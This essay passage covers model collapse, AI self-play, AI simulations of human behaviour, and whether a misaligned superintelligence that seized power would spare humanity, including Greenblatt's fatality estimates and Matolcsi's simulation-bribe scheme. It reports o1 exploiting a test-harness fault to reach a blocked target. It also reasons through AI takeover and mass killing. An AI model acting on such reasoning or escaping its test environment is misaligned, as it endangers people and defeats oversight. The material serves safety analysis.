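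Developers can keep their existing text when they generate new text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) finds that the error keeps growing when synthetic data replaces real data, but stays within a fixed limit when synthetic data is added to the real data.

A simple example shows why. Suppose someone estimates the average height of a population from a sample, and call the expected squared error of that estimate 1. A machine then invents a second sample of the same size, scattered around the estimate in the way real heights scatter around the true average. If the next estimate uses only the invented heights, it adds a new error of 1 to the old one, and after k generations the total is k. If it pools all the heights so far, the newest sample makes up only 1/k of the pool, so the error after k generations is

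1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645.

| Generation | Error if invented data replace the old | Error if all data accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) takes its name from this limit and argues that it applies much more widely. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is unavoidable when synthetic data entirely replaces real data, but that keeping even 1 per cent real data changes the result.

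Other work is less reassuring about how much synthetic data a model can tolerate. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) also finds that enough real data prevents collapse, but in its model, later generations stay close to the first only if there is exponentially less synthetic data than real data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that several earlier analyses rely on one fixed batch of real data. It studies developers who keep collecting more, and calculates how much weight they must give the new real data to prevent collapse.

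In the height example, the error with accumulated data never falls below 1, because invented heights add no information about the population. If someone measured a new sample of real people in each generation and pooled only the real heights, the error would fall to 1/k. So an AI can avoid collapse by keeping old human data, but to learn more it needs new observations, from people or instruments.

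### Learning without human examples

Go is the classic case of AI no longer needing human examples. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned from records of human games. A year later, its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules, learned by playing against itself, and won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi.

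Self-play avoids the collapse that Shumailov and colleagues observed, because the rules of the game determine who won. A program that plays bad moves loses more often and learns to avoid them, whereas a language model that copies its predecessor's mistakes gets no such correction.

The computer scientists David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton think this kind of learning will spread. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that most of the human data that could improve a strong system has already been used or soon will be. They expect that AI will learn mainly from the results of its own actions, and that this experience will eventually far exceed the human data used today.

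Their main recent example is AlphaProof, the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more. A formal proving system checked its steps, so it could learn from its own proofs without learning invalid ones. They also cite the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, which taught a model to solve problems by rewarding success instead of showing it how people solve them. That model had already learned from a large amount of human text, so it is better evidence that AI can improve beyond human examples than that it can do without them from the start.

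Games, formal proofs and much of programming have the advantage that a computer can check the answer. Silver and Sutton accept that earlier self-taught agents failed to get from such closed problems to open-ended ones. They hope future agents can do so by learning from measurements of the world, such as the strength of a new material or the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. This is a forecast by two longstanding advocates of learning by trial and error, and many useful measurements are slow or expensive to take. Even if an AI could learn about materials this way without any more human textbooks, it would be limited by how fast it could run experiments.

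Silver and Sutton also warn that an AI confined to human thought would inherit human errors. An AI trained on the ideas of 5,000 years ago might attribute physical events to spirits until experiments corrected it.

### Why developers still pay people

For now, developers rely on people for much more than existing text. People write example answers, choose the better of two responses and correct work that no program can grade. Scale, a company that supplies training data, credits its contributors with a central role in AI progress. It has a commercial interest in that view, but Silver and Sutton also describe expert examples and human preferences as standard in training language models. Evaluation also depends on people, including the skilled workers whose task completion times METR uses as a benchmark.

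Part of this demand exists because the customers are human. A developer who wants an assistant to give good advice has to find out what people consider good advice. In Silver and Sutton's example, an AI can improve a cake recipe only if someone reports how the cake tastes. A paperclip maximiser would not need such reports, because it can count its own paperclips.

Human ratings can also limit what an AI learns. If an expert scores a plan before anyone has tried it, the AI can't learn that a plan the expert dislikes would have worked better. Silver and Sutton call this an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance. They want rewards to depend on the results of the AI's actions, which would leave less rating for people to do.

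### Simulating a thousand people

Researchers have begun to use models in place of people even to predict how people will behave. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 Americans about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. They then gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer as that person would.

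The test included 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The simulations matched people's answers 69 per cent of the time. People who took the survey again two weeks later matched their own earlier answers 81 per cent of the time, so the simulations were about 85 per cent as accurate as the people themselves. Simulations given only a person's age, gender, race and politics reached 71 per cent on this measure.

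In a revised version of the study, Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model from Anthropic, and combined the interviews with survey answers. The simulations now matched 72.8 per cent of people's answers, while the people themselves matched 79.5 per cent when asked again, which raises the relative score to about 92 per cent. Guessing the most common answer to every question would already match 59.3 per cent, for a relative score of 75 per cent. The simulations therefore covered about two thirds of the distance between that guess and people's own consistency.

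In economic games, where people decided how much money to share or whether to trust a stranger, the simulations did no better than guessing the average choice for everybody. On a scale from 0 to 1, that guess had an error of 0.28, and the simulations' errors ranged from 0.27 to 0.29. People's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. The simulated players came closer than the real ones to maximising their earnings. In five psychology experiments, the simulations also exaggerated the effects, by a median factor of almost five even when given the fullest information.

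One result suggests that an AI might quickly exhaust what a person can tell it. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80 per cent of each interview, the accuracy of the survey predictions fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. The 96 minutes of conversation they removed might matter more for questions that aren't on the survey.

### A harder test

An independent test gave much poorer results. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) used simulations built from people's answers to more than 500 questions. They invited the same people to 19 new studies and asked each person's simulation the same questions. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as whether people would share a particular article or apply for a particular job.

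They scored accuracy from 0 to 1 by how close each simulated answer was to the real one.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None (the model's usual answers) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographic facts only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Over 500 personal answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Giving the model hundreds of a person's answers therefore hardly improved its accuracy over giving it a few demographic facts. The answers did help the model tell people apart, as the rising correlation shows, but a correlation of 0.2 is weak. The simulated people also varied less than the real ones on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues estimate that the average answer of all the simulations was about as informative as the average answer of ten real people.

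The revised study by Park and colleagues addresses some of this. Its best simulations matched the person they represented 73 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for a generic simulation, so they picked up individual differences. A newer model may explain part of the improvement, but Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and found no overall gain. The choice of questions may matter more, because Park and colleagues used the widely discussed General Social Survey, whereas Peng and colleagues included new studies that could not have appeared in the training text.

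The results on default effects support this explanation. People tend to keep an option that someone has already selected for them. The simulations showed this tendency strongly in a classic published experiment but not in a new one, probably because the model's training data included the classic result. This is good but limited evidence for the experience argument, because current simulations are weakest in unfamiliar situations, where an AI would have the most to learn from living people.

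An AI may need less detail to simulate groups than individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tests a model that is small enough to run on a laptop and uses no interviews or individual records. On survey questions held back from its training, it put about 4.5 per cent of answers under the wrong options, compared with 5.1 per cent for a statistical model based on demographics. Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 did better than the small model on a separate set of new questions. The small model was still trained on results from similar surveys, so its knowledge of the groups came from people, though they supplied it once and in aggregate.

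### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to predict what people do in psychological experiments, rather than what they say in opinion surveys. For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, they collected data from 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made over 10 million choices in tasks such as gambles, memory tests and choosing which of several slot machines to play. They described each experiment in words and used the records to train Llama, an open language model from Meta, for five days on one chip. They called the resulting model Centaur.

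The team held back a tenth of the participants for testing and measured the probability each model assigned to the choices those people made. Converted to a typical probability per choice, the scores were about 64 per cent for Centaur, 56 per cent for the original Llama and 57 per cent for the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments for which the team had such a model.

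In one test, Centaur also predicted people's choices better than the alternative models when magic carpets replaced the spaceships in a task from its training data. Logical reasoning was harder because the training data contained no studies of it. Centaur gave people's responses on those problems a typical probability of only 19 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for Llama.

Critics object mainly to the claim that Centaur models human thought. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur predicts behaviour without proposing a mechanism that produces it, and could in principle be trained on data that has nothing to do with minds. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that two systems can give the same outputs even if only one of them thinks. Peng and colleagues found that their simulated individuals did worse when built on Centaur than when built on GPT, perhaps because Centaur's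 underlying model is weaker or because the tasks were too different from its training.

The critics' point matters even if an AI's only goal is to make good predictions. A model that has only learned patterns in past behaviour may fail when circumstances change, and the AI using it may not notice until it compares the predictions with what real people do.

### How much leverage data gives people

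A need for new human data gives people some leverage now, because experts can refuse to write training examples and the public can refuse to answer surveys. But they can't take back the text and records that developers have already copied, and competition among suppliers weakens their bargaining power over new data.

Even a lasting need for human data might protect only a small sample of people. Centaur was trained on data from fewer than one in 130,000 of the world's people, and Park and colleagues worked with just over a thousand.

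These experiments can't show how long the need will last, because they test current methods on particular tasks. In Go, a program that had learned from human games achieved victory, and less than two years later so did one that had learned without them. The need may last much longer where no computer can check the answer, such as when predicting how people will react to something entirely new.

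## Reasons to spare people that do not depend on their usefulness

An AI would need people for data, labour or repairs only until it could get the same things elsewhere with fewer resources. A reason to spare people would be more secure if it didn't depend on what they could do for the AI.

### What such a reason has to do

Suppose people do a job worth 100 units to the AI, and machines running on the same resources could do it too. Replacing people with those machines would also yield 100 units, so the job gives the AI no reason to prefer people. A reason to spare people avoids this objection in two cases. In one, the AI gains something from people being alive that nothing it built in their place could provide. In the other, it loses nothing by leaving people alone, because it has no use for what it would take from them.

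An AI whose goal could be fully satisfied might lose nothing by sparing people. An AI that cared slightly about people would benefit directly from their survival. Even an indifferent AI would benefit if someone else gave it something in return for keeping people alive, since it could not get that by replacing them with machines.

### An AI that has enough

An AI whose only goal was to make a million paperclips and no more would need about a tonne of steel, which nobody would miss. After that, it would have no use for the sunlight on people's fields.

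Yudkowsky doubts that such AIs would keep people safe, because companies would build others. He writes that if OpenAI made an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and try again. If OpenAI stopped, Meta or some start-up would continue. People would be safe only if every powerful AI were content with little, and the most profitable ones are unlikely to be.

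He also thinks that training an AI on harder and harder problems makes it more tenacious. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to break into a server, but the server had failed to start. The model found a fault in the testing set-up, used it to start a new copy of the server, and had the copy print the secret text it was looking for. Like the agents METR studied, though, o1 had a target it could fully meet, so the test shows tenacity but not an open-ended goal.

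The argument about companies also has a gap. A satiable AI strong enough to overpower humanity could stop anyone from building a rival, and it would have a motive, since a rival might want the steel in the first AI's paperclips. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (September 2025), by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses a similar case. Greenblatt thinks some AIs may not want rapid industrial growth, but if several AIs hold power and only some of them want it, it will happen unless the others reach an agreement with them or fight them. Even AIs that didn't want such growth might kill people as a side effect of something else.

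Yudkowsky also replies that a lazy AI might build one that isn't lazy. Suppose an AI accepts any plan with at least a 99 per cent chance of producing a million paperclips. Building a powerful assistant that maximizes paperclips would meet that standard, and might take less effort than making the paperclips itself. An AI's willingness to settle for "good enough" therefore doesn't rule out a disastrous plan, though the AI might instead choose one of the many harmless plans that are also good enough.

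Yudkowsky also argues that at least one part of an AI's goal is likely to be open-ended, because limits on space, time and effort would make a goal more complex, and training is more likely to produce goals without them. Even an AI with a goal of a million paperclips could keep using more resources if it tried to make as certain as possible that it had them, for example by recounting them, guarding them and building defences against asteroids.

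The gain from such precautions soon becomes tiny. Suppose the chance of losing the paperclips is one in a million and is inversely proportional to the AI's resources. If the AI already used nearly all the Sun's light, taking the Earth's share as well would raise its chance of keeping the paperclips by about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁶. An AI with no other concern would still take that light, but almost any reason to spare people would outweigh such a small gain.

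People themselves might be a bigger concern for the AI than the sunlight. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, written partly in reply to Grace's essay on ants, Nate Soares points out that people who have built one superintelligence could build another. Even a one in a trillion chance that a new rival would destroy its paperclips would matter about 2,000 times as much to the AI as the sunlight. Carl Shulman replied in the comments that an AI could prevent this without killing anyone. He thought several superintelligent guards for each person would use few resources compared with human bodies. A satiable AI would therefore have little reason to take what people own, but to spare them it would also have to find guarding them as safe as killing them.

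### What an open-ended AI would give up

An AI with an open-ended goal does lose something by leaving people alone. The Earth blocks sunlight like a disc with the Earth's radius, R, while the Sun's light spreads over a sphere whose radius is the distance to the Sun, d. The Earth's share is therefore

πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or a little under half a billionth. People could live on much less. At 100 watts each, as Yudkowsky notes, eight billion people need only 800 gigawatts. The middle row of the table uses the earlier assumption of 2,000 square metres of cropland for each person.

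| What the AI leaves people | Power in watts | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| The sunlight on their cropland | 1.9 × 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10⁻¹² |
| Only the energy their bodies use | 8 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Yudkowsky's comparison with Bernard Arnault was meant to answer the argument, sometimes drawn from figures like these, that a superintelligence would not bother with the Earth. Arnault could easily give a stranger $77, but he would do so only if he wanted to, not merely because he can afford it. Even if he spent $77 at a time at random, he would run out of money before he had paid for three billion things, and he would be choosing from far more than three billion. Likewise, an AI that encloses the Sun to collect its light would leave a gap facing the Earth only if it wanted something there to live. It wouldn't have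 to attack people to kill them, since the Earth would freeze without sunlight.

In the short term, an AI that spared people might lose more through delay than through lost sunlight. It would start on Earth, and the fastest way to build its first factories and spacecraft might make the planet uninhabitable. In a comment under Soares's essay, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth livable would slow an AI down by closer to a month than a year. He estimated the total gain from killing people at between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources. Greenblatt expects the delay would probably be less than a month, and thinks even preserving the natural environment would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach.

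### Whether slight concern would be enough

Christiano accepts that an AI with no concern for people might kill them for their resources. But he argues that those resources would matter so little to the AI that even a tiny preference about people would outweigh them. Humanity would gladly spend a trillionth of its income, about $100 a year, on many things, such as respecting gods that people are fairly sure don't exist. An AI's preferences are likely to be a messy result of training in which people featured prominently. He could accept a probability as low as 50 per cent that an AI would care slightly about people, but not one as low as 10 per cent.

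Mohseni's model requires an AI devoted almost wholly to human welfare in an example where people need a fifth of all resources. If they need only a billionth, the same formula gives a required weight on human welfare of less than two in a million at a capability of 1,000.

By the same reasoning, an AI with a slight dislike of people, or a slight preference for using the Earth in particular as a data centre, could kill everyone for an equally small gain. Christiano acknowledges this, and it is one reason he still thought an AI takeover would have about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions.

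Readers of Yudkowsky's essay objected that Arnault does give money away. One estimated his donations at about $100 million, enough to give $77 to more than a million people. But he chooses his own causes, and a stranger can't expect to be one of them. Another reader imagined an AI saying it had many more deserving cases closer to home, such as earlier AI models in need. Others answered that people would be asking only to keep what they already had. This distinguishes them from most possible causes, because the AI has to decide how to treat people who already exist, even if it decides to ignore them. That is a fair point about an AI that cares slightly about people, but an indifferent one would have no reason to treat them differently from rocks.

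Whether an AI would spare people depends as much on what it cares about as on how much it cares. Carlsmith distinguishes being nice to others, which means giving some weight to what they want because they want it, from wanting to fill the world with a favourite kind of thing. Someone who wanted only as much pleasure as possible would have a reason to kill everyone, because human bodies are an inefficient way to produce pleasure. An AI that valued happiness, conversation or human faces might similarly replace people with something that provided more of what it valued.

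Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans. He doesn't count this as sparing people, because he expects the AI to build an improved imitation instead. He compares the AI to people who preserve a wild landscape but alter it to suit their tastes. They might remove the suffering of wild animals, for example, and end up with something quite unlike the original.

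Christiano has argued in reply that anyone trying to help a weaker species would normally notice if it hated the proposed help, and try something else. People are the only highly intelligent beings anyone has observed, and most of them care slightly about weaker creatures. According to Carlsmith, Yudkowsky thinks this trait came from human evolution, or perhaps from evolution generally, and that AIs won't by default have it in any form people would like. One example is too few to settle how common kindness is among intelligent beings, but it makes it hard to justify being nearly certain that an AI would have none, especially since developers reward AI for treating people well.

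### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs seized nearly all power, about half of the people then alive would die, with about a one in four chance that everyone would. He counts drastically changing someone against their will as death, but not scanning and emulating a person who agrees to it. He describes his notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative.

He thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because they cared or because somebody else rewarded them. He puts the chance that a slight motive would fail at 20 per cent, which leaves about a 70 per cent chance that people would be protected from industrial growth.

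A slight motive to spare people could fail for several reasons. An impatient AI might lose much more than a billionth of what it values by waiting a month to protect them. If several AIs were racing to expand, one that paused to protect people could fall far behind, even though the AIs would lose almost nothing if they all paused. Christiano considered this kind of conflict the most likely cause of extinction. An AI might also neglect a very small concern, as people and organisations often do when it has little to do with the rest of their work.

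Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction from industrial growth at 15 per cent. He adds 4 per cent for AIs that want to kill people or alter them drastically, and 5 per cent for deaths during the takeover, when an AI that is not yet secure may find mass killing useful. Slight concern for people would do little to prevent those takeover deaths. Such an AI might give up a billionth of its resources to spare people, but a better chance of winning is worth far more to it than that.

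These results depend heavily on the 85 per cent chance of at least slight care. One reader who shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. He reasoned that if people had managed to make AIs care about them in the right way, the takeover probably wouldn't have happened. If the figure is 12.5 per cent and a slight motive still fails to protect people one time in five, their chance of protection from industrial growth drops from about 70 per cent to 10 per cent. Nobody has evidence that could decide between these figures, so the estimates are most useful for identifying the source of the disagreement.

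People who survived might also lose the Earth. Greenblatt notes that an AI that cared very little about people might let the oceans boil while keeping them in a shelter. It might also scan their brains and run the scans as computer emulations, which he thinks could take about a thousandth of the resources needed to preserve the planet.

### Payment from people who succeeded elsewhere

The trade and experience arguments concern an AI that is indifferent to people, not one that cares about them slightly. David Matolcsi's proposal in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) is meant to work even for a paperclip maximiser. Matolcsi traces the idea to a message that Rolf Nelson posted to an online discussion list in 2007, and Bostrom later discussed it briefly.

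Matolcsi imagines that people somewhere build a superintelligence that shares their values, and eventually control a large part of the universe. They use a small part of it to simulate societies that are about to build AGI. The simulations are good enough that an AI that has just taken over one of these societies can't tell whether its world is real. The people running the simulations then watch what the AI does.

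To earn the reward, the AI must stop anyone from building other dangerous AIs, and do so without harming people. It must then rewrite its own code so that it will let people live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. If it succeeds, it receives ten planets in the real universe to use more or less as it likes; otherwise it can expect at most a computer to run on.

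An AI that took over the real Earth would face the same choice without knowing that its world was real. Let q be the probability it gives to being in such a simulation. Sparing people then makes sense for it if

q × reward > (1 − q) × cost of sparing people

Suppose that sparing people will either earn the AI ten planets or lose it one. It should spare them if the probability of the reward is greater than one in eleven. This holds even if the AI doesn't care about people or need anything they can make, because the reward is for keeping them alive.

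Ten planets may be far too little. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that each year of delay puts about three more galaxies permanently out of reach because the universe is expanding. That is only one part in five billion of everything reachable, or perhaps one in a hundred million if aliens are also spreading. Matolcsi proposes working out what a simulated AI expects to lose and giving it considerably more. He thinks enough people care about their friends and families to set aside a ten-millionth of their resources for this.

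The offer might be even better for an AI with a satiable goal. If it wanted only to keep existing, an extra planet would be worth almost nothing to it, but being switched off in a simulation would be a disaster. Matolcsi suggests guaranteeing that such an AI survives if it hands power to a successor that shares human values. It would have a 50 per cent chance of survival if it only spared people, and at most 25 per cent if it harmed them unnecessarily.

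### No free gifts

Under some versions of decision theory, the study of how agents should choose, two agents that can predict each other may cooperate without ever making contact. People have hoped that an AI following such a theory would be generous. Soares has argued that this hope is a misunderstanding, because a paperclip maximiser cooperates only when it gets more paperclips as a result, and nobody can get half the universe from it by offering less than half in return. Matolcsi agrees, but replies that he is asking for one planet and offering more than a planet in return.

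The size of a fair payment depends on how often people succeed. Suppose that people keep control of AI in a fraction p of all the worlds like this one, and that misaligned AIs take over in the rest. If sparing people uses a share c of each AI's resources, the successful people must pay at least

(1 − p) / p × c

out of their own resources to make it worthwhile, assuming that the AI values paperclips equally wherever they are. The table takes c to be one billionth.

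| Worlds in which people succeed | Least that successful people must pay, as a share of all they have |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 billionth |
| 1 in 5 | 4 billionths |
| 1 in 100 | 99 billionths |
| 1 in a million | about a thousandth |
| 1 in 10 billion | about ten times everything |

If p is as high as 1 per cent, people in the worlds that succeed could easily offer the AI enough to spare the others. Soares, whose comments Matolcsi quotes, warns that p might be far smaller than people's own estimates of success. Someone may give humanity a 20 per cent chance only because they do not know what will happen, even though the outcome is already almost fixed. If success would now take 75 lucky coin tosses in a row, people succeed in only about one such world in 4 × 10²², and the survivors could hardly offer enough to secure a single star for everyone else. Matolcsi answers that the AI should also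 count worlds that diverged from this one long ago, and civilisations that merely resemble humanity. The AI would then also have to guess whether people there would give up resources to save people here.

Soares suspects that one large flourishing universe is worth more than two small ones, so people who succeed in aligning their AI might prefer to use their resources for other things. Matolcsi promises to contribute if he is ever in a position to, and thinks a small minority could provide everything needed. But the researcher Wei Dai doubted that anyone today can bind their future self. He compared the promise to a child's vow to spend all their money on comics if they ever became rich. Another commenter replied that an AI might put the chance of people keeping their word at 50 per cent, in which case doubling the offer would make up for the doubt.

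The AI also has to consider other possible simulators. In the same discussion, Lucius Bushnaq pointed out that a victorious AI could run simulations to reassure its earlier self that it may safely ignore people. If AIs win in 99 worlds out of 100, they have 99 times as many resources for this as people do. Bushnaq doubted that such a contest would be necessary, because a sensible AI would disregard the number of simulations and choose the policy that produces the most paperclips across all these worlds. On that view, the AI's choice depends on how often people succeed and how large a reward they offer. Other simulators might reward something else, such as efficient paperclip production. If the AI thought they were as likely as Matolcsi's and offered as much, the two possible rewards would cancel out, leaving the AI with its ordinary reason to take the Earth.

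Matolcsi lists other ways his plan could fail. The AI might not take simulations seriously, or might want something so terrible that no decent person would provide it. It might also use weapons of mass destruction to win quickly, since losing a few planets from its reward would matter less to it than a better chance of taking over.

### If scans are good enough

A buyer may also accept less than people's physical survival. Matolcsi would give ten planets to an AI that left people alone, and two to one that killed their bodies but ran conscious emulations of their brains.

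Suppose, in line with Greenblatt's rough figures, that sparing the Earth means giving up one planet and that running everyone as emulations means giving up a thousandth of one. If the AI thinks it has more than about an 11 per cent chance of being in Matolcsi's simulation, it does best to leave people on Earth. If the chance is below about 0.05 per cent, it does best to ignore the offer. In between, it would get the most paperclips by scanning everyone and killing their bodies. If the buyer gave nothing in return for emulations, the threshold for leaving people on Earth would fall to about 9 per cent, and below that the AI would have no reason to scan anyone before killing them.

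If the AI instead sold people's stored brain states to aliens, which Soares finds plausible, it would need only an archive and wouldn't have to run any emulations.
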